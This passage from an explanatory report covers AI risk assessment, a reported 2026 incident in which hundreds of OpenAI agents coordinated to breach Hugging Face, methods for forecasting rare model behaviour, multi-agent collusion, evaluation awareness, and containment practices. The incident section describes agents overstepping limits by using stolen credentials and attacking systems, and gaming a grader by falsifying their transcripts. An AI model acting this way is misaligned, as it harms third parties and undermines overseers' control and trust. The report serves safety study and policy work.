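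Financial regulators come closest to assessing these links. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) about reliance on a few suppliers and about correlated trading. The Board can recommend rules but can't inspect an AI company. European supervisors have stronger powers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts, and supervisors can inspect the suppliers they designate as critical. Supervisors could also use the registers to count how many banks rely on the same AI supplier.

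The register of contracts covers only finance in Europe, and it doesn't show how the agents would affect each other if one of them failed. The scientific panels look across industries but can't demand records. Nobody appears to be responsible for assessing a cascade that starts in one AI company's model, passes through another company's agents and ends in a hospital or a power grid.

### What the law requires

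Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. But each audit covers one developer, so it wouldn't show how that developer's agents interact with a competitor's agents, or how many hospitals depend on both.

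Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models to check whether a provider is obeying the law or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies in METR's exercises faced no similar consequences for leaving.

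These powers may not cover everything METR saw. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this means the Commission cannot inspect companies' internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission might have to wait until a model reaches the market to inspect it, while METR has already tested unreleased models by invitation.

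Under the EU AI Act, the Commission could give models from several providers the same test and see whether they make the same mistakes, even if none of the providers volunteered. The Act also defines systemic risk to include harm that can spread from a model to the businesses that build on it. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider. But each developer assesses its own models and can't order a competitor to supply agents for a joint test.

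The Commission's power to evaluate models also doesn't let it inspect a hospital's backup plans or a bank's cash reserves. For finance, European officials could combine information collected under the two laws, though neither law makes this anyone's job. The registers of contracts could show which banks depend on which AI suppliers, and evaluations under the AI Act could show whether those suppliers' models fail on the same inputs.

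## Did assessors foresee the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

Assessors foresaw the kind of event but not its size or form. In May 2026, METR judged that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly begin operating without permission on a small scale, and expected the danger to grow within months. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents together attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. METR was right that the danger would grow, but it gave no probability or number of agents, and one incident can't show how good a forecasting method is.

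### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. Without any person directing them, some agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own.

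According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. An internal team noticed such messages in late May, but the leaders who later handled security didn't know how significant the messages were. In early July the agents' heavy activity caused an internal service to fail. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages again.

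METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The count covers only those six days, so the total for May to July is unknown. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's report didn't say how many agents were involved, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

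Most of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers anyway, but they assumed that an automated grader would also check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

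OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the attack only after an internal alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

### METR's forecast and the outcome

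METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, a week after the first unauthorised message. OpenAI's staff didn't notice the messages until late May, so METR could hardly have known about them. METR had gathered its evidence in February and March, before OpenAI began the May and June training runs that produced the model behind most of the attack. The incident can therefore test only what METR expected to happen next, not its judgment of the agents it examined.

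| METR's view in May and June 2026 | What happened by late July | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | About 700 agents attacked another company together | Held, though the group was not small |
| Agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation | OpenAI missed the importance of the messages while investigating an outage, but identified its agents a day after the later alert | Mostly held |
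| Agents could not keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down | OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July | Hardly tested |
| Rogue deployments would become much harder to stop within months | Agents worked together for days and did things that none could have done alone | Right direction, but METR gave no measure |
| No catalogued incident involved effective removal of evidence | Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, all in small experiments | No longer a guide to what agents would do |

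Whether the incident was a rogue deployment depends on how strictly one reads "without human knowledge or permission" in METR's definition. OpenAI had started the agents and given them computing time, but it hadn't permitted what they did together. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote afterwards that agents would probably be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months, or by about February 2027. If a rogue deployment has to be covert and lasting, the incident was a step towards one.

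The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They altered their records mainly to fool the grader they imagined, and most of their messages were on a service that OpenAI controlled. The incident is therefore weak evidence for METR's view that agents couldn't hide from an active investigation.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for the May report, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both overstepped limits and deceived someone, and in five, the deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

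That was a poor guide to the future, as METR's own caveats suggested. The 44 cases weren't a random sample. METR picked 18 from its own tests because they looked interesting, and 21 of the 24 public ones came from Anthropic's documents, probably because Anthropic had published more detail than others. Even if the sample had been random, by the 3/n rule up to about 7% of all such incidents could have involved effective removal of evidence. METR also warned that companies might have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

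The falsified records at OpenAI were easy to spot. METR found no case of an agent successfully editing old records, but couldn't rule it out because a good enough edit would leave no trace.

### The kind of event and its size

Other assessors had also warned about groups of agents. The United Nations panel's warning about testing agents only one at a time came out a week before the agents rebuilt their message board. On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which placed this incident and two other recent ones at Level 2 on IST's scale for loss of control. That rating could not have taken into account METR's count, which came out almost three weeks later.

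Cotra's experience shows how little a general warning helps predict the details of a particular event. When she began investigating in late July, she already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. She still expected that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. She had heard that agents were leaving each other notes, but suspected that this was a garbled account of something routine. She also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks.

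She was wrong on each point, and two other findings surprised her. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and many worked hard to alter their records. Even a specialist who knew the attacker, the victim and the date badly misjudged the scale, so a forecaster writing in May had little chance of getting it right.

A company that expects a few agents to break out separately would watch each agent closely. If it expects hundreds to share their discoveries, it also has to watch every service where they could leave messages, including services built for other purposes. METR's forecast gave companies good reason to improve their monitoring, but no specific reason to prepare for large numbers of agents sharing discoveries.

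Hindsight can make METR's forecast look better than it was, as it can with the warnings before Three Mile Island and Columbia. Suppose that 20 groups each warn of a different AI incident, and each incident has an independent 5% chance of happening within a year. There is a 64% chance that at least one happens, and whoever warned about it will seem to have foreseen it. METR's warning was more specific than most, since it named a type of failure, a type of company and a rough period. But METR had only called a small rogue deployment plausible, so a summer without one wouldn't have proved the forecast wrong.

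A numerical forecast would have been easier to score, but not from one case. If METR had given such an incident a 30% chance by September and a sceptic had given it 3%, the incident would have favoured METR's forecast by ten to one. But a forecaster who gave every imaginable incident a 30% chance would have done just as well. Distinguishing METR from that forecaster would take a long list of forecasts, including some for incidents that never happened. For the same reason, METR's failure to predict the scale of this one incident doesn't discredit its method.

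### Six days at OpenAI

Much of what the public knows about the agents' cooperation comes from three people: Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The original plan was for them to spend two days at OpenAI in late July, but after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. It also increased the number of transcripts they could read from about 285 to about 1,300. Cotra says they discovered on the second-to-last day that the agents had tried to alter their records. They would probably have missed this if OpenAI had kept to the original plan.

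OpenAI chose the period the investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This scope excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They did not examine three things an assessor would need to know to predict the next incident: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

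OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR accepted about $400,000 in free computing but, as usual, no payment. It also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected what it drafted and redacted.

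The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and cut off access, even for its own researchers. They had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had supplied about 5% of the agents. Its reviews often favored the agents. One review did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials and falsely described its work. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

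Some critics said that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, since OpenAI chose the period it covered, could cut the text and could refuse to invite METR next time. Others replied that OpenAI had repeatedly extended the access it first offered. Both points are fair. METR reached its own conclusions, several of which embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI decided which part of the incident METR would investigate.

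The investigation also fell short of METR's own recommendations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the outside researchers could not run the main model, and its training was out of scope.

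### Bad goals or bad management?

In its September brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the United Nations panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It warned that stopping these agents doesn't show that people can control more capable ones, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. The panel relied on METR's investigation and the two companies' own disclosures, so its agreement with METR about the facts adds little independent support.

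In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions long known to researchers had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. These closely match the motive, means and opportunity that METR had assessed in the spring. The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

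Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had put too much blame on the technology. They wrote that its brief "frames corporate misbehaviors as a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that the company gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want governments to hold companies liable for the harm, which wouldn't require settling the argument about catastrophic risk first.

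OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. The company calls the incident a "warning shot", but admits that it ran these tests without its customer safeguards or its monitors of agents' reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate how effective the monitors are, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

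Poor management explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why hundreds of them with different tasks worked together. OpenAI believes they did so because it had trained agents to work in teams. This doesn't excuse the company, since it also chose the training. But making OpenAI pay for the damage wouldn't reveal whether the next model would behave the same way. Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

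Tucker and colleagues also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its intentions. This weakens METR's claim that agents attacked mainly to learn about the grader, because that claim depends on how the reasoning is interpreted. METR's findings about the number of agents and the break-in itself don't rely on that interpretation.

The panel's independence also came into question when Ahmed (2026) reported, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Like the earlier complaints about how the UN chose the members, the report is a reason to check the panel's conclusions but not evidence that they are wrong.

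The argument about blame matters in practice to assessors because they have to predict how a company will behave as well as how its agents will. OpenAI was monitoring a large majority of its coding agents' internal work, but it was not monitoring these tests. An assessor who asked only about the coding agents would have received an accurate and reassuring answer that left out the tests.

### Was it a cascade?

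The attack was a cascade because one agent's actions repeatedly led others to go further. The board used in the attack began with one agent's request for help, and 53 agents had posted on it within three hours. Later, an agent found login details for Hugging Face and shared them, and hundreds of others joined in. One agent paused because it judged an action on Hugging Face's systems to be unauthorised, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The failures also crossed company boundaries when the agents took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base to attack Hugging Face.

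Some agents left the board after recognising that others were breaking into real systems, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, but many of those may have finished before it began, so the figure doesn't measure how many refused.

The incident was also a common-cause failure. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, many had impossible tasks, and all could reach the same poorly monitored service. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that other agents had set one up five hours earlier, so similar agents in the same situation were finding the same forbidden solution independently.

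This mixture makes it hard to calculate R, which measures how readily failures spread. Every agent could read the whole board, so nobody can say which agent recruited which. The numbers also rose partly because OpenAI started new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so an assessor who treated all the growth as contagion would overestimate R.

The cascade was small compared with a rare catastrophe. OpenAI says that its customers' data and products were unaffected, and that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. No published account describes failures spreading to the many companies that rely on Hugging Face.

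OpenAI had already accidentally broken the chain once when it wiped the earlier messages in July. New agents were communicating again within a day of the tests restarting, because they had the same training, the same kind of impossible tasks and another way to leave messages.

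## Can tests reveal failures that are very rare or need many agents?

Tests can reveal some failures that are too rare to appear in an ordinary trial, and experiments on groups of agents have produced failures that no test of a single agent would show. But researchers have checked their forecasts of rare behaviour on at most 500,000 queries, while people send language models billions of queries a day. Most experiments on groups are small or tightly restricted. Both kinds of test can also mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

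### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

By the 3/n rule, a model that answers 1,000 test queries harmlessly could still give a harmful answer to 3 in every 1,000. Testers can learn more from the same queries because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. If testers measure the probability of a harmful answer to each query, they can distinguish a query that gets one once in 1,000 tries from one that gets one once in a billion, although both would almost certainly get a refusal on the first try.

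Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast how a model would behave on many more queries than they had tested. They measured the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, took the ten highest values, and worked out how quickly the highest values rise as the number of queries grows. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst query in about n, the method assumes that

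−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ,

where C and k come from the ten highest values. Suppose that a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table:

| Worst query in about | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 (10⁻⁰·⁵) | Forecast |

The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, and the forecast extends this pattern. A tester who sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have had about a 98% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

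The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst test query had a 2% chance of a harmful answer instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 49%. At 0.5% it would be 17%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on four of Anthropic's models, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, because some misses were much larger. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they made up about a third of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

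They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers up to 500,000 queries once each. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each had a one in a million chance, 500,000 queries would have a 39% chance of producing at least one. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts' average error was equivalent to a factor of about 20.

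Most of these experiments counted an answer as harmful only if it matched one fixed sentence, because calculating the probability of a given sentence takes little computation. Counting any useful instructions is more realistic, but testers then have to ask each query hundreds of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to use fewer answers. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, about 50 of 500 answers from the copy would be harmful. Testers would count each of those as a thousandth of an answer, which gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. Five hundred answers from the original would have a 95% chance of including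 no harmful ones. In the experiments, this method matched direct measurement with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per question can miss many harmful answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, 313 harmful questions. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

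All these forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as testers sent before it. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source, so the assumption held in their experiments, but they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. Rewording a question can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Llama's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

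Companies can reduce this problem by taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This works less well when people start using a model for something new, such as making payments, because there are no past queries for that use.

Estimates of the rarest behaviour are also hard to check, because nobody can run a model often enough to test an estimate of one failure in a trillion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to models that outsiders can use only through a company's online service. It claims accuracy only in the range where failures could also be counted directly.

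### Estimating the risk without a bad example

These methods work best when testers can find queries that sometimes lead to the bad behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action even when nobody can find a query that causes one. Someone who doesn't know the code to a six-digit lock can still know that a random guess has a one in a million chance of opening it. ARC hopes to do something similar for AI by analysing a network's internal calculations instead of its answers.

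In a simplified version of ARC's example, a network acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1 query in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and no search would find such a query. But if the features always occur together, the probability is 1 in 100. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well researchers understand the connections between the features.

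ARC gives an example of how easily a method can miss such a connection. One layer of a network does a complicated calculation, and the next layer repeats it and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but a method that models one layer at a time could treat them as two separate coin flips and put the chance of agreement at 50%.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often language models with one, two and four layers produce rare outputs. They chose outputs, each a single word or part of a word, that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input, but gave the estimation methods only about 65,000 runs. The best method based on internals split the network's internal state into two parts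 and combined every first part with every second part, which can turn 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was more accurate than simple sampling, but less accurate than searching for inputs that produced the rare output.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) improved on this with a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps, much as a one in a million event can consist of six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each. On the same small models, this method was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's. The older method could still score better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, because its estimates tended to be too high. That bias might suit someone checking for catastrophic behaviour, but it could be a drawback for someone who has to investigate every alarm.

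The Alignment Research Center had a clearer success in May 2026. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a simple network's average output from its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. In some cases it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

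But those networks were untrained and had random weights. Training creates the kinds of connection that the method can't yet handle. According to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, it would be a major breakthrough for the method to do as well as sampling on a trained model with just 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that the research has a clear enough goal. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that some patterns inside a network can't and shouldn't be explained, which leaves researchers unsure where to stop. A 2026 reply from ARC's side described ARC's current answers as bolder and easier to prove wrong, though not necessarily more comforting. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

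Even a full understanding of a network would not tell researchers which queries people will send it. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group has spent very little time on real-world inputs. For now, the approach shares this weakness with forecasts based on sampling.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

A group of agents can fail even if each one would pass every test on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen even when agents have the same goal. For example, one company's driving agent may learn to pull over to the left for an ambulance, and another's to the right. Each works well among copies of itself, but together they could block the road. In a conflict, agents have opposing goals, as when two buyers'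 agents keep outbidding each other until either would lose money by winning. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high.

A group's behaviour can also depend on a detail that looks trivial in any one agent. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of riots. In a trading version of the model, 100 agents hold the same share. The first sells on bad news, the second sells once one agent has sold, the third once two have sold, and so on, so bad news makes all 100 sell. If the second agent instead waits for two sales, only the first agent sells. An assessor who tested every agent separately would find 99 of them identical in the two groups and would have little reason to worry about the other one.

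Experiments with language models have produced similar surprises. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a study in which groups of agents developed biases that no single agent showed. It also describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees over a week and closed 186 deals. Employees with stronger models got better deals, and those with weaker models didn't notice. Evaluators would have missed the problem if they had only tested whether the weaker agents could complete a sale or surveyed the employees who used them.

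Microsoft researchers used Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market, to study 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The business agents could manipulate the customer agents, which also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Businesses therefore gained far more from replying quickly than from making a good offer. If only one customer's agent does this, its owner loses a little money, but if every customer's agent does, businesses have little reason to compete on quality.

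Agents can also learn to collude without being told to. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews simulations in which competing agents, each seeking its own profit, decided how much of each product to sell. The agents divided the markets between them without an explicit agreement. In one of the studies, curbing the collusion required strict enforcement of rules. Many of these markets had only two agents, so they show that collusion can happen but not how common it would be among thousands.

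The percentage of harmful agents that a small group can tolerate may not hold for a larger one. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulated a financial market in which some agents were harmful, and agents' messages affected trades, which then affected prices and later decisions. Larger societies collapsed at a smaller fraction of harmful agents, though a larger number. As a hypothetical example, 10 harmful agents might bring down a society of 100, while 50 might bring down a society of 1,000. An assessor who tested only the small society could conclude that anything below 10% was safe, when the larger society might collapse at 5%.

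The design of a simulation can also create a false cascade. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents to study how changes in their values affect the group. Each agent started with between 7 and 9 units of resources and used between 0.9 and 1.1 units a day. With identical amounts, agents without an income would all run out on the same day, and an observer could mistake this for one failure causing another.

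Cost limits what researchers can learn about rare collapses from these experiments. Each run is one trial of the whole group, so even after 50 runs without a collapse, the chance of one could still be about 6% per run. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues is hard to apply here because it needs a probability for each query, and researchers would have to repeat a whole simulation many times to estimate one probability.

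### Stress tests and crisis exercises

Stress testers assume that a failure has happened and ask what would break next, so they don't need to know how likely the failure is. European regulators did this with floods at nuclear plants after Fukushima.

The Bank of England has done this for a whole financial system, though not for AI. In an exercise that ended in November 2024, it asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock. It then combined their answers and asked again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks didn't intend to make, which neither side could have discovered from its own plans.

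An exercise on AI could work the same way. Organisers might tell ten hospitals that the AI system that schedules their staff has failed. Suppose each hospital plans to hire 20 temporary workers from the same agency, which has only 60. Each plan looks sound on its own, but together the hospitals are 140 workers short. In the second round, the organisers would announce the shortage and ask which operations the hospitals would cancel. In the third, they would ask where those patients would go.

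Governments have started to rehearse AI incidents, mainly in cybersecurity. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to practise responding to an AI security incident. It held a second exercise that September and published a guide to sharing information during such incidents in January 2025. In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee urged financial regulators to run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI. These tests would come closer to covering cascades than the cybersecurity exercises did, because a market shock involves many firms reacting to one another.

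Participants in these exercises may overlook a consequence, hide a weakness from competitors or behave differently in a real crisis. The exercises also can't show whether the assumed failure is likely.

### When a model recognises a test

The most serious threat to tests of AI behaviour is that some models can tell a test from real use and act differently. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that this had become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. METR raised the same concern in March about Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had no hidden bad goals.

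Researchers disagree about how well AI systems recognise tests. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated", but offers no measurement. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), written by someone who builds such tests full time, argues that the leading models are not especially good at recognising them, and that people sometimes mistake other odd behaviour for this skill.

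Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that a grader would score their work.

What matters for a forecast is whether a model suspects a test more often during tests than in real use. Suppose that it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect one. If it suspects a test in a fraction t of tests and a fraction u of real uses, then

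real rate of misbehaviour / measured rate = (1 − u) / (1 − t).

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspected one 90% of the time in tests and 50% of the time in real use, it would misbehave five times as often in real use. If it suspected 99.9% of tests and never suspected one in real use, the real rate would be 1,000 times the measured one. If it were equally suspicious in both, the measured rate would be right, so a model that constantly suspects it is being tested is easier to assess than one that can spot tests accurately.

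More testing doesn't correct this error, because a million test queries would measure the same wrong rate as a thousand, only more precisely. The method of Jones and colleagues might not reveal the error either. The highest probabilities could still follow a smooth curve that was too low, so testers would see a good fit and trust the forecast.

Agents are even more likely to recognise a test when it involves a group. If each of 100 agents had an independent 2% chance of recognising a test, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. That agent could then tell the others on a shared message board. Copies of one model might also all notice the same clue at once.

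ARC hopes that its approach could eventually distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one, even if both behave perfectly in every test. The deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for real use, so its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe should be higher. But a model could wait for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle, and ARC acknowledges that its current ideas wouldn't catch every such case. Stress tests on people and organisations avoid the problem of detecting deception, because the testers assume that the AI has already failed.

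Testers can also make tests harder to recognise by using real queries. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to models already in use, which would reduce the gap between test queries and real ones. Using real queries is fairly easy when a model only answers questions, since testers can send it the same question a thousand times, but they can't let an agent make the same bank transfer a thousand times. They have to build an imitation bank instead, and any flaw in it could reveal the test to the agent.

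## What stops a failure from spreading after deployment?

Companies can limit how far an AI failure spreads even if nobody predicted it. They can release systems in stages, restrict what agents can do, isolate systems from one another, use more than one supplier, halt agents automatically, undo their actions and train people to take over. Each practice takes time or money, and none can reverse a permanent harm. Companies can also investigate and report their failures so that others don't repeat them.

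An assessor who can't predict how an AI failure will start can still examine how far it would spread. Lowering R, the measure of how readily failures spread, limits the harm whatever the first fault was, just as a fire door helps contain a fire however it started.

Researchers have begun to give this approach more weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats society's resilience to AI failures as a separate research area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents.

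### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a few users first, and to everyone only if nothing goes wrong. In 2024, if CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of its customers and waited an hour, the file would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

In 2026, OpenAI gave a few staff a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

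OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages: research on isolated computers, use by staff, and use by customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

Under their principle of "validated deployment", Casper and Mindermann add that the tests for releasing an agent should depend on how much it can do alone and how sensitive its work is. They describe a scheme from Amazon's cloud business in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security problem.

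Small trials mostly reveal common failures. Suppose a trial includes 1% of users, who make 10 million requests in a day. A failure that happens once in a million requests will probably appear about ten times, but one that happens once in a billion has only a 1% chance of appearing. After full release, with a billion requests a day, the rarer failure would happen about once a day.

A small trial can also miss a fault that would cascade in a full deployment. Suppose a fault spreads only between agents with the new version, that agents meet at random, and that R would be 2 if every agent had the new version. R would be only 0.02 with 1% of agents on the new version, and it would stay below 1 until half of them were. A company could avoid this problem by starting with a complete group, such as all the agents in one city's hospitals, instead of a random 1% of agents everywhere.

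Staged release is riskiest when an update fixes a weakness that attackers are already using, because most customers stay exposed while they wait for it.

### Limits, barriers and second suppliers

Under the rule of "least privilege", engineers give each agent only the access its task requires. An agent that arranges nurses' shifts, for example, needs to change the roster but not to delete patient records. Engineers can also limit how many other agents each one starts. If one agent starts three others, and each of those starts three more, there are 13 agents after two rounds and 88,573 after ten. Casper and Mindermann note that Anthropic's service for running agents limits both the number of rounds and the number of agents working at once.

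Speed limits give people time to react. An agent that makes ten payments a second could make 90,000 wrong ones in two and a half hours, while an agent limited to one a minute could make 150. The limit would also slow correct payments, so a busy company will be tempted to raise it.

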